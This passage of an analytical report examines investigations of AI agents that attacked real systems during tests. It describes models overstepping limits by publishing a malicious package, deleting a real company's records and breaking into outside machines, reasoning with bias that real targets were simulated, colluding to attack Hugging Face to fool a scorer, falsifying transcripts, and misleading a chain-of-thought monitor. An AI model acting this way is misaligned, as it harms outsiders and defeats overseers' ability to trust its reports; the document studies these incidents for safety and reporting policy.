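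- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software registry, and used credentials leaked by one of the 15 systems that installed it to enter a security company's database.
- An internal research model, about as capable as Mythos 5, broke into an unrelated company's system after its assigned target had shut down.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target, copying user data and deleting records.

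In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident among transcripts that its first search had missed. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had tried in January to quit an exercise it could no longer complete, and when the quit command failed, it broke into an outsider's machine. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

### From sincere belief to biased reasoning

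In July, Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The prompts had told the models they were offline, so the models assumed the real systems they found were part of the exercise. Anthropic thought this belief was arguably reasonable but said the lengths Mythos 5 went to fell short of ideal behavior.

Opus 4.7, the oldest of the three models, recognized that its target was real and carried on. Mythos 5 suspected that it was on the real internet but then convinced itself that it was not. The internal model, the newest, recognized that its target was a real company and stopped. Anthropic warned against reading much into three isolated incidents, but said the pattern was consistent with more advanced models behaving better.

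A month later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic promised a deeper analysis, which followed in September. The analysis attributes the incidents partly to two kinds of misalignment. One is biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing. The other is recklessness, a tendency to keep working on a task even when this could cause harm.

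The main reason for the change was that the July account had relied on the models' own reasoning to establish what they believed. Anthropic now says it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said. One of its automated monitors had the same problem. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions in the Mythos 5 transcript, because the chain of thought kept describing the environment as simulated. Without the chain of thought, it flagged about 50%.

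The misconfiguration remains a cause on either account. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the test machines had been offline, as intended. But the attacks may also have depended on something about the models. Anthropic used resampling and context ablation to test this.

### Mythos 5: more doubt, same behavior

Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the tool results that the model had received during the incident, one at a time. The copies judged 79% of them to be evidence of a real system. In the original run, Mythos 5 had clearly read new evidence that way only three times, after about 1% of its actions. After 72% of its actions, it described the results as part of the simulation, and after 27% it did not address whether the system was real.

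Some of this gap is legitimate. The copies had to answer a direct question, and they had not read a prompt saying that there was no internet access. A model that trusts its prompt should start with long odds against being online. Suppose those odds are 99 to 1, and that each new piece of evidence is twice as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. Seven independent pieces would then make the real internet slightly more likely than not:

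(1 / 99) × 2⁷ ≈ 1.3

The pieces of evidence in the transcript were not independent of each other, because anyone who built a convincing copy of the internet would get many details right. But a reasonable starting assumption doesn't excuse every way Mythos 5 interpreted the evidence over nearly 1,900 actions. For example, when security companies' scanners installed its package, it took them for scripted actors in the exercise.

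Anthropic also paused the transcript at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model decided to publish the package, about 88% of its answers acknowledged that they might. That figure fell to about 15% by action 250 and was close to zero by the time the model published the package, around action 1,400, although the evidence had not weakened. Late in the run, the figure jumped back to about 40% after a compaction, which replaced the earlier part of the transcript with a summary. This suggests that the accumulated text was helping to sustain the model's belief that its actions would not affect real systems.

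The most informative tests changed the evidence and let the model continue for five turns. At action 67, just before Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package, the investigators added technical details suggesting that the system was real. The share of replays in which the model reasoned that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it took actions outside the test environment in about 45% of replays, the same as without the added details. Evidence that the system was fake made no clear difference to its actions either. At an earlier point, before it had done anything harmful, the rate of such actions stayed between roughly 74% and 89% whatever the evidence.

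The added details made Mythos 5 mention much more often that the situation might be real, but they may have done little to convince it. When the investigators asked after these replays whether its actions might affect real people or systems, only 17% of answers acknowledged this with the realistic evidence, compared with 10% without it, and the error bars overlap. The replays therefore don't establish that Mythos 5 didn't care whether it harmed anyone.

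A stronger edit did change Mythos 5's behavior. When the investigators added a line to a tool's output stating that the system was on the public internet and was not a replica, Mythos 5 never tried to publish the package by its original route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated place to publish it instead. The added line gave no order and only corrected a false belief, so the result supports part of the July account. The belief that the environment was simulated does seem to have been a cause of the attack. The result doesn't support the idea that Mythos 5 had formed that belief reasonably.

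Anthropic also tried reminding Mythos 5 that only the systems named in its task were in scope, and varied how many turns the model took between the reminder and the next decision.

| Turns since the reminder | Replays in which Mythos 5 stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

Anthropic calls this a "momentum effect" and found the same pattern in the other two incidents it studied closely. It suspects that a model's continued activity weakens the instruction. Another possible explanation is that the editing gave Mythos 5 a precedent for ignoring the reminder. If the intervening turns came from the original run, which had no reminder, the edited transcript shows a model receiving the reminder and carrying on regardless. An investigator could test this by letting the model write those turns itself after reading the reminder.

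Some of the other evidence is weaker. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 27% of answers when the investigators described the question as a private note that operators would not read, and in 13% otherwise. When it admitted some chance of real harm and the investigators asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or reduced its activity in only 7%. In one exchange, it lowered its estimate that the target was real from 5% to at most 2%, calling the first figure a lazy hedge. Anthropic argues that contradictory answers can't all be honest reports of what the model believed, but the model may have had no settled belief and produced a new estimate for each question.

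Tools that read the model's activations produced similar suggestive evidence. One of them, which describes activations in plain language, indicated that the environment was real at 44 of the 234 actions where the written reasoning described it as simulated. Anthropic considers this inconclusive because the tool's descriptions can be fabricated. Karvonen and colleagues got poor results with such tools, which is a further reason for caution.

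### The internal research model: a lucky stop

The internal model did more to find out where it was. After its target shut down, it wrote about 50,000 tokens (word fragments) of reasoning and ran tests to see whether the internet it had reached was real. It concluded that it was in a sealed replica and that the neighboring machines were targets for other contestants. It recognized a real company only much later, and then stopped.

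That behavior had encouraged Anthropic in July. In September, Anthropic replayed the moment of recognition many times, running each replay for up to ten actions.

| Change to the transcript | Replays in which the model backed off |
|---|---|
| None | 5.5% |
| Company made to look fictitious | 0% |
| Reasoning made to begin with a neutral statement | 14% |
| Reasoning made to begin by saying the target was real | 100% |
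| Reasoning made to begin by saying the internet was simulated | 0% |

So the model usually continued, even with the company's real name in front of it. The 5.5% may still underestimate how likely it was to stop eventually. If it had an independent 5.5% chance in every ten actions, its chance of stopping within a hundred would be

1 − 0.945¹⁰ ≈ 43%

But if the same reasoning led a model to continue at each decision, a model that didn't stop the first time might never stop. Anthropic doesn't know which possibility is closer to the truth.

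The 100% rate shows that the model would not knowingly continue against a real target, at least once its own reasoning included a plain statement that the target was real. Interrupting the reasoning with a neutral opening, which served as a control, raised the rate somewhat, but nowhere near 100%. However, the investigators wrote the statement that the target was real, so the test doesn't show how often the model would have reached that conclusion unaided. In replays of its earlier deliberation, the model decided 75% of the time that the internet was simulated.

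It also read the evidence with bias, though less than Mythos 5 did. A separate copy of the model judged 66% of the evidence from the deliberation to be signs of a real system, compared with 31% in the original reasoning. When a questioner told the model that it had accepted evidence for a simulation and explained away evidence against it, the model always conceded at least some bias. This is weak confirmation because the question was leading.

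Two further experiments show what the model was trying to do. When the investigators showed it only unambiguous evidence that the internet was real, it never attacked the real systems, but it always began looking for other targets that might be simulated. When they changed the instructions to let it quit without penalty if the environment had failed, it quit in every replay within four turns of finding its target gone. When the replays started later, at the point where it was debating whether the internet was real, it quit within ten turns in 40% of them.

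The impossible task and the lack of a way out were therefore also causes of the attack. This suggests a strong tendency to finish the task, and makes a general wish to break into other people's computers an unlikely explanation. Palisade suspected a similar tendency in models that resisted shutdown.

### Opus 4.7: the question of permission

Opus 4.7 never believed that its target was simulated. In answers to follow-up questions, it said 89% of the time that the company was real and 75% of the time that it was authorized to access the system. It tended to assume that the organizers of the exercise had an arrangement with the company. If this mistake caused the attack, evidence about permission should change the model's behavior, but evidence that the target is real should not.

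Anthropic tested both. The table separates replays where the model only read pages or data from those where it did something more intrusive.

| Added to the transcript | Reading only | More intrusive actions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 47.9% | 20.8% | 69% |
| A record showing the company was years old | 50.0% | 16.7% | 67% |
| A banner on the company's system forbidding access | 20.8% | 2.1% | 23% |
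| A note from the operator forbidding access | 0% | 0% | 0% |

This is the clearest of Anthropic's results because the prediction covered both the edit that should work and the one that should fail, which is the kind of specificity that Rothman and Greenland accept. By the formula used for amoxicillin rashes, the banner would have stopped Opus 4.7 from touching the real system in (69 − 23) / 69, or about two thirds, of the replays in which it did so. It would have prevented more intrusive actions in about nine tenths of the replays in which they occurred.

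The banner is better evidence about the cause than the operator's note, because the note ordered the model to stop and would probably have worked whatever the model believed. The percentages are consistent with 48 replays of each version of the transcript. If that was the number, the zero result excludes only true rates above about 6%, by the rule of three.

Opus 4.7 had no good basis for believing it had permission. In replays of key moments, its reasoning considered who owned the system or whether it had authorization only 1.5% of the time. When the investigators asked who had granted the authorization and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model always conceded that it had none. This question was also leading, but the model had no grant of permission to cite.

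Opus 4.7 seems to have thought it had permission for this attack, so in that sense the attack was a mistake. But the model deleted a real company's records without asking whether it was allowed to, which would be negligent in a person. "Mistake" is therefore too generous, and Anthropic's term "reckless" fits better because it describes conduct worse than an honest error but short of deliberate wrongdoing.

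Anthropic has studied the early version of Opus 4.6 less closely, and reports no replays of that incident. In its reasoning, the model almost always treated the machines it attacked as part of the exercise. It raised the possibility that they belonged to an outsider in only 1% of passages, all at one stage of the run. But it tried to quit eight times, and the quit command didn't work. The environment's faults explain more of this incident than of the other three.

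### Other models in the same position

If the tests were entirely at fault, other models should have behaved the same way in the same position. Anthropic inserted several models into each of the three main transcripts just before a harmful step and let each take one turn.

No single ranking of the models by how often they held back fits all three situations. In replays of the point where Mythos 5 committed itself to publishing the package, Mythos 5 held back only about 23% of the time, Claude Mythos 5.1 about 85%, and the newer Claude Opus 5 every time. In the Opus 4.7 transcript, Opus 4.7 held back about 17% of the time and Mythos 5.1 about 82%. But in the internal model's transcript, Opus 5 almost never held back, while the older Opus 4.6 did so about 85% of the time.

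These substitutions probably make the replacements look better than they are. Investigators studied the Mythos 5 transcript only because Mythos 5 had attacked someone in it, so Mythos 5 was bound to look bad at that point. The replacements also started from another model's decisions and had only one turn in which to go wrong.

Anthropic therefore built a simulated exercise that models could start from the beginning. The only solution lay outside the permitted systems. Across 150 runs, Anthropic counted how often each model did something severely harmful, such as breaking into an outsider's system or deceiving a person. Mythos 5 did so in 82% of runs, Mythos 5.1 in 33% and Opus 5 in 31%.

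The difference between Mythos 5 and the two newer models is far too large to be chance, but it doesn't show steady progress. Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, both older than Mythos 5, scored 21% and 22%, so Mythos 5 looks like an outlier. Anthropic says Mythos 5 did worse than every other production model in all the rebuilt scenarios, but its figures contain an exception. In coding tasks that tested whether models would try to get out of a restricted environment, Mythos 5 tried in 59% of runs and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 70%.

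In every run with a severely harmful action, the model had described its situation as fake in some way. Mythos 5 called the whole environment simulated in 76% of those runs. In the rest, it accepted that the infrastructure was real but claimed the people it dealt with were bots or actors. This time it was right that nobody was real. The automated auditor that ran the exercise was also trying to provoke bad behavior, so the rates probably overstate what would happen in a fixed environment.

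### A second laboratory's evidence

In a separate incident in July 2026, UK AISI was testing several models on a cybersecurity challenge and had deliberately allowed them internet access. It found that agents had taken unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and did so in 9 of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a stranger's software project. It caused no real-world harm, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026).

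Two incidents in different tests, with different reasons for the internet access, are evidence of what Hill called consistency. A misleading statement that the model was offline can't fully explain the attacks if the same model also attacked strangers' systems when it was deliberately given internet access.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, replayed AISI's incident from just before the attack. They edited the summary of earlier work that Mythos 5 received, adding up to 16 pieces of information that suggested or stated that the project's maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. It still continued the attack in every replay, even with all 16. When they also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK",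 it attacked in 3 of 25 replays.

This seems to conflict with Anthropic's finding that one plain statement stopped Mythos 5 from publishing its package by the original route. The position of the information may explain the difference. Anthropic put its statement in the latest tool output, while Järviniemi and colleagues put theirs in a summary of past work, which moved further back in the context with every turn. Anthropic's scope reminder also lost much of its effect within a few turns. If this explanation is right, Mythos 5's answers about what it believes are a poor guide to what it will do, because the question draws attention to facts that the model neglects while working.

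The investigators also examined Mythos 5's arguments. It often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant. Human programmers use such assistants too, so the file was about equally likely whether the maintainer was a human or an AI. In the Bayesian method, its likelihood ratio was close to 1, so the file should not have changed the model's estimate. The investigators listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, and Mythos 5 used them more than any other model tested, including less capable Claude models. Every invalid argument they saw favored the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Carelessness alone should have produced some errors in the other direction, so this is good evidence of bias.

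In AISI's own set of 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, compared with 1% for Opus 5 and 0.3% for Mythos 5.1. AISI's figures for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 are much lower than Anthropic's 31% and 33%, partly because AISI counted only this final stage of an attack. In both sets of results, Mythos 5 was the worst of the Claude models tested.

Järviniemi and colleagues doubt that the newer models' low rates prove better alignment. Mythos 5 mentioned that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of runs, while the newer Claude models mentioned this much more often. A model may behave well only because it recognizes such a test. Suspicion could have the opposite effect in Anthropic's comparisons, since a model that thinks everything is fake may be more willing to attack. An investigator therefore has to distinguish a model's belief that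 nothing is real from its belief that someone is checking its behavior.

### Searching for a cause in training

If Mythos 5 was an outlier, something in its training may explain why. Anthropic looked for the origin of the model's biased reasoning and did not find a single cause.

It first scored several generations of models for biased reasoning in 12 simulated scenarios, from 1 (best) to 10. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 averaged about 1.7 and 1.6, and Mythos 5 about 4. Older models such as Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8 scored worse, at about 4.5 to 5.9. Yet Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8 carried out severely harmful actions in only 21% and 39% of runs in the rebuilt exercise, compared with 82% for Mythos 5, so biased reasoning alone can't explain the difference.

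Greater ability may be part of the explanation. Järviniemi and colleagues found that when Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 did not go through with an attack, their reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles, whereas Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 mostly wrote that an attack would be harmful or out of scope. A less capable model with the same disposition as Mythos 5 could look safer only because it gives up sooner.

Anthropic then examined reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practices tasks and receives rewards for good results. Milder forms of biased reasoning appeared in roughly 2–4% of practice runs. The most common form was arguing that a violation didn't matter because the automatic tests wouldn't check for it. These rates did not rise during training, so Anthropic doubts that the rewards were encouraging the behavior.

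Another pattern was much rarer but more similar to the incident. In about 0.025% of its practice runs, Mythos 5 justified reckless or dishonest acts by saying that a website or application was simulated. In one run, it paid for a ticket with a colleague's card because it believed, correctly, that this was "a sandbox anyway". Anthropic suggests that a model trained largely in simulations may come to assume it is in one whenever it is unsure. This mechanism is plausible in Hill's sense, but there is no direct evidence that it produced the attack.

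The best evidence about training comes from a comparison of closely related models. Anthropic has practice tasks that teach a model to accept failure when a legitimate obstacle blocks it. It trained one version of Mythos 5 with a few of these tasks and one without, and released the version without them, partly because employees found it more usable. Anthropic now thinks removing the tasks was a mistake. In a later experiment, it resumed Mythos 5's training from a midway point with a wider range of these tasks. The resulting model averaged about 2.8 for biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released Mythos 5 and 5.2 for the model at the midway point.

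This is a much cleaner model substitution than comparing different products, because the two models share most of their training. It may not completely isolate the effect of the practice tasks, because the released version was also newly penalized for asking unnecessary questions, which could have discouraged it from checking. The comparison also measured biased reasoning in 60 short simulations per model, and nobody has shown that the retrained model would have left the software registry alone.

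### How far to trust the experiments

Anthropic acknowledges several weaknesses. The investigators could not give the models access to the real internet again, so in the longer replays another Claude model made up the results of their actions, and unrealistic results may have affected their behavior. The replays also began partway through each run, with the model's earlier misbehavior still in view, so they are better evidence of what might have stopped an attack already under way than of why it began. The rebuilt exercise avoids that problem, but it is simulated from start to finish.

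Language models also graded most of the results, and people could check only some of the grades. Anthropic trusts comparisons between two versions of a transcript more than any single rate, because a grader that is too strict with one version will usually be too strict with the other. The drop from 69% to 23% for Opus 4.7 is therefore more reliable than the 82% rate for Mythos 5.

Anthropic was also assessing its own product. Its main conclusion in September was less flattering than the one in July, which makes it easier to believe. The claim that its newer models behave better suits the company and deserves more suspicion, especially given AISI's doubts about whether those models recognized the tests. AISI is not a disinterested judge of its own incident either, because it had chosen to allow the internet access and it shared findings with Anthropic as they both worked.

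Anthropic has signed an agreement for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to investigate all four incidents. METR is to have wide access to transcripts and to employees, who may share confidential information with it. The agreement runs for eight weeks, and the two organizations can extend it. AISI is also giving METR its transcripts. As of early December 2026, METR does not appear to have published its findings on either set of incidents.

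*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published in October, relied solely on an internal report from August, and Anthropic had the right to veto its publication. Anthropic has released the Mythos 5 transcript, so outsiders can judge that model's reasoning for themselves. They can't rerun the internal research model, so for now the only evidence that it stopped by luck comes from Anthropic.

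## The Hugging Face attack and what a report must preserve

Anthropic could rerun the models that had attacked outsiders during its tests. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents carried out a much larger attack, and the outside investigators could not run the model behind most of it. They had to judge the agents' motives from records, some of which the agents had falsified.

### The attack

OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent must break into a program by exploiting one specified flaw. This is impossible for an estimated 30–40% of the programs. The agents were supposed to work separately, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate. About 700 of those attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, because they thought it would help them pass the test. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model and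 the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has released. These figures come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written by two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research, which also studies AI safety. OpenAI did not find evidence that its own agents were responsible until July 20, a week after the attack ended, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026).

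### Judging motive in six days

The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They had about 1,300 transcripts, including the chains of thought, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol agents to search and summarize them, then read selected passages themselves and checked what they could.

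To learn why agents joined the attack, they had an AI label every reason it found in the reasoning of the 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour.

| Reason | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To learn about the program that scored the test, or to reach it | 97 |
| To find solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| To obtain shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| To explore whatever was there | 44 |
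| Another agent had assigned the work | 25 |
| To reset the program they had to break into | 25 |
| To help other agents | 21 |

METR concludes that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. When the AI had to choose one main reason for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60% of agents and solutions or earlier attempts for about 30%.

The agents' situation supports this conclusion. They had already worked out how to produce the correct answers, so most had little need to steal them. But they believed that a scorer would read their transcripts and reject any answer obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so they could have passed by submitting the answers they already had.

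Still, a count of stated reasons is weak evidence about causes, as Kimi K2.5's whistleblowing showed. A better test would be to tell an agent, truthfully, that nobody will check how it got its answer. If it then submits the answer without attacking Hugging Face, the attack depended on its false belief that someone would check. The investigators couldn't run this test on the main model because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it and blocked access even for its own researchers.

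The evidence that the agents knew they were doing something wrong is stronger. They often wrote that the attack was outside their task, and the investigators found no agent that concluded the attack was an intended part of the task. One agent reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Mythos 5, by contrast, repeatedly reasoned that its targets were simulated. The agents' statements are more believable than Mythos 5's because a model that is inventing excuses has little reason to write that its action is unauthorized.

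However, this search covered only 10 to 30 transcripts. By the reasoning behind the rule of three, finding no such agent in 30 transcripts rules out only rates above about 10%, and finding none in 10 rules out only rates above about 26%. A later search of all the transcripts found three to six agents that considered alerting a person, though none of them did so.

The 700 attackers also can't count as 700 independent cases. They read one another's messages, and some may have treated requests from other agents as instructions. An OpenAI researcher pointed out that the company had trained its agents to collaborate in certain settings. Of the 533 agents that had been in contact with the others for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined in. That could reflect a shared disposition, the influence of the group, or both. Rerunning some of the agents without the messages would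 help separate these explanations.

### The part played by impossible tasks

OpenAI's own analysis, as Forlini describes it, found that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another came from the hardest 22%. A hard task was therefore

(0.93 / 0.22) / (0.07 / 0.78) ≈ 47

times as likely to come up as an easier one. This is a far stronger association than the one Hill cited between smoking and lung cancer. Some of it may arise because agents with hard tasks keep running for longer and so have more time to find the others. The figure also concerns discussion, and not every agent that took part in the discussion joined the attack.

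An impossible task was also not enough by itself to make an agent join the discussion. If OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents and gave 30% of them impossible tasks, at least 6,000 agents had such tasks, but only about 1,200 agents joined. The rest may never have come across the discussion, so we can't assume that they would have refused to take part.

The model may have mattered too, but the 95% figure doesn't show how much, because METR does not say how many of the agents ran on each model. Readers can't tell whether the internal model was unusually likely to attack or whether most of the agents in the test simply ran on it. Drug-safety assessors have the same problem when they know how many people fell ill but not how many took the drug.

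### What falsified transcripts do to a causal judgment

A drug cannot alter a patient's chart, but agents had falsified passages in about 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined. All the falsifications they found were small, obvious tests. They saw no agent hide a whole course of action this way, and would have expected to find some intermediate cases if any had. They could not rule it out, though, because a better falsification would be harder to notice.

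The main effect of falsification is to make a clean record weaker evidence that an agent did nothing harmful. Suppose a reliable transcript would show a harmful action 95% of the time. An investigator who starts with a 50% probability that the agent took the action, and finds no sign of it, should multiply the odds by 0.05, which lowers the probability to about 5%. If falsification cuts the chance of a visible sign to 70%, the multiplier is 0.30 and the probability falls only to about 23%. These numbers are invented, but they show why even a modest risk of falsification makes it much harder to clear a model.

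The evidence about motive is less affected. The agents falsified records of what they did, but a search found no attempts to manipulate their chains of thought. As far as the investigators could tell, the falsification was also meant to fool the automated scorer, not people.

Falsification would cause a different problem for anyone replaying the event. The agents saw the same false results that appear in their transcripts, so an investigator with access to the model could still resample an agent's next decision. But if the investigator rebuilt the surrounding system from the transcript, it wouldn't match the real one. The best protection is a second record that the agent can't reach. In this case, the investigators relied on Hugging Face's own published timeline for some technical details.

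### The limits of the investigation

Most of the transcripts were missing some activity. The investigators picked 100 messages at random and traced 93 of them to the exact actions that had produced them. They estimate that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the main channel. The transcripts did not give times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated them from moments when an agent had seen the time. In a test of these estimates, the median error was about 12 seconds and the largest was about nine hours.

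They also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyze the attack, although the model had taken part in it. One of their analysis agents described a plainly deceptive act without making clear that it was deceptive. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. METR found no sign that the model was lying but is not confident that it would have noticed a lie.

The investigators state their confidence in words, not on a scale. They call their answers preliminary, say they did not have time to check the table of motives carefully, and say they understand this incident less well than simpler ones that people can investigate by hand. This tells readers where the doubts lie, but it would be hard to compare their confidence with another team's in a different incident.

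OpenAI set the terms of the investigation, which allowed the investigators to answer seven agreed questions about events between June 26 and July 13. They could not examine how the behavior arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. These excluded questions matter most for deciding whether the model was disposed to act this way. OpenAI could also remove any information that was not already public, and it allowed the published report to quote no more than 30 passages from chains of thought.

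Critics responded that an investigation isn't independent if the company under investigation controls the scope, the redactions and whether the investigators are invited back. METR partly concedes the point. It took no payment but accepted about $400,000 in free computing credits from OpenAI. It says the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders affected its judgment during editing, but it stands by its conclusions.

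Some of the excluded questions come up in OpenAI's own account. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, the company concluded that the breach was as much a failure of alignment as of security, and that the behavior had emerged more than two months earlier. Forlini reports that OpenAI found unintended communication between agents "rose sharply over the course of training". Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warning signs that the company missed before the attack. This evidence makes training a plausible cause, but the investigators had no chance to check it.

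### The case for letting outsiders in early

The investigators' findings changed a great deal between visits. At first they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They tried to trace 15 messages about the attack, but could match only three to transcripts in that set. They pointed out the gap, and OpenAI assembled a much fuller set for the third visit. They learned only then that agents had succeeded in falsifying their transcripts.

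The outside assessors had more influence over what OpenAI collected because they didn't wait for the company to finish its own investigation. They could also question researchers who were still working on the incident. OpenAI benefited too, because the outside assessment informed the analysis in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. Critics are right that the inquiry was not fully independent, but the access was still worth having. The result is best read as an informed account of the material OpenAI supplied.

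### Anthropic's simulation

Anthropic could not test OpenAI's internal model, so it built a simplified simulation of the attack and tested its own models in it. Each model received a task it could not complete honestly, and could find notes from other agents about attacking a simulated Hugging Face. The attack steps were deliberately easy so that the results would reflect a model's willingness to attack rather than its skill.

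None of Anthropic's eight production models attacked. A version of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had trained to exploit flawed rewards attacked in 38% of runs, with an error bar from about 26% to 52%. The ordinary Opus 4.8 was among the eight, so this is an unusually clean model substitution. It suggests that rewarding a model for cheating can make it prone to attack outsiders when it can't pass a test, and that an impossible task doesn't lead every model to attack.

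The error bar is about the size that 50 runs would produce. If Anthropic also ran each production model 50 times, a result of zero excludes only true rates above about 6%. In the real incident, 700 of at least 20,000 agents attacked, which is at most 3.5%, and a model that attacked 3.5% of the time would have about a 17% chance of showing no attacks in 50 runs. But this comparison somewhat understates the simulation's evidence, because the simulation put every model in the position where an attack was most likely. Among the real agents that had been in contact with the others for some time, more than 90% joined.

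The simulation doesn't show that OpenAI's model acquired its behavior in the same way, though OpenAI acknowledges, in a passage Forlini quotes, that some opportunities to exploit rewards "can still slip through". The simulated models also read notes that other agents had supposedly left, whereas the real agents received replies from hundreds of others.

### What a usable report contains

Under the European guideline on post-approval safety data, a drug report is valid if it identifies a patient, a reporter, a suspected drug and an adverse event. Those four facts are enough to count the case, but an assessor who can't get more information may have to call it "unassessable". An equivalent AI report would name the reporter, the model and the run, and describe what the model did. Regulators could use such reports to notice similar events accumulating, but nobody could tell from a single report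 why the model acted as it did.

To find that out, investigators need to be able to recreate the model's original situation. The table lists what this requires, with the nearest equivalent in a detailed drug report.

| Needed for a replay | Nearest equivalent for a drug | In the Hugging Face investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Complete transcript with times | Dated history of the event | Gaps, some falsified passages and estimated times |
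| Exact model version and settings | Product, batch and dose | Main model locked away |
| Full instructions | Directions given to the patient | OpenAI's report omits the prompt |
| State of the files before the event | Patient's condition before treatment | Resets erased some of the agents' recent work |
| Responses from outside services | Other drugs and exposures | Partly covered by Hugging Face's own timeline |

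A model's public name is not enough to identify it, because a company may change the model without changing the name. European regulators ask for the batch number of a biological medicine for a similar reason. Settings such as temperature also matter.

A report has to include the full instructions, word for word. A paraphrase of the prompt in the blackmail experiment could easily have left out the instruction that made most of the difference. Investigators also need everything else the model read, including summaries of its earlier work and messages from other agents. Forlini notes that OpenAI did not publish the prompt it gave its agents, so outsiders can't repeat the test with different wording.

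A copy of the files is especially important when the event destroyed some of them. To test an explanation of why the agent in the invented case deleted the audit logs, an investigator would need to know what was in the folder and what the faulty disk tool reported about it.

Outside services are the hardest part to preserve. Investigators can replay a service's recorded responses only until the model does something it didn't do the first time. After that, they have to simulate the service, as Anthropic did.

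A company doesn't have to publish all of this. Model weights are valuable and some transcripts contain stolen data, so a sealed copy that authorized investigators could use would be enough. OpenAI says it encrypted its internal model after the attack, which is a sensible precaution. If the company keeps the encrypted copy, investigators could still run the model later in an isolated environment.

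### When the law requires a report

Laws on incident reporting have to specify how sure a company must be about the cause before it reports. In US drug trials, a company must report when there is a "reasonable possibility" that the drug caused the event, which the regulations define as having evidence that suggests a causal relationship. A single case can be enough if the event is rare and strongly associated with drugs. The regulations' examples include angioedema, the kind of swelling that affected the woman on spironolactone. For more common events, the company may need to compare rates between the treatment and control groups.

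| Rule | What triggers a report | Main deadline | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| US drug trials | Serious, unexpected event that the drug may, on some evidence, have caused | 15 days, or 7 if fatal or life-threatening | 2011 |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incident with an established or reasonably likely causal link to a high-risk AI system | 15 days, with less time for the gravest cases | August 2026, but see below |
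| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | January 2027 |

Article 73 is the closest equivalent to the drug rule, but its practical effect is uncertain. It covers only high-risk systems on the EU market, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for most of these systems until as late as December 2027. Article 73 would generally not cover an internal research model, whereas the US drug rule applies to products that are still experimental.

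California's law covers models that a company uses only internally. Most of its categories of reportable incident require an actual death, injury or catastrophe. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The Hugging Face attack injured nobody, so the law would have required a report only if that exception applied, which is debatable.

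None of the three AI laws requires a company to establish that a model's disposition caused an event before reporting it. That is sensible, because the deadlines are too short for that. A 15-day deadline, counted from when OpenAI found evidence of its agents' involvement, would have fallen on August 4. By then the outside investigators had made only their first visit and had transcripts of a minority of the activity. A 72-hour deadline would have expired before they had agreed terms with OpenAI. Article 73 allows a company to submit an incomplete first report and a fuller one later, much as drug companies send follow-up information about a case.

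Article 73 also requires the company to investigate, but the company may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes until it has told the authorities. California's law specifies only that a report include the date, a short description, the reasons the event qualifies and whether it involved internal use. A company could provide all of that even if it had discarded everything needed for a replay.

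### Standing access for outside assessors

Two arrangements announced in late 2026 may make it easier to secure the evidence in time. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff members access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had made agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

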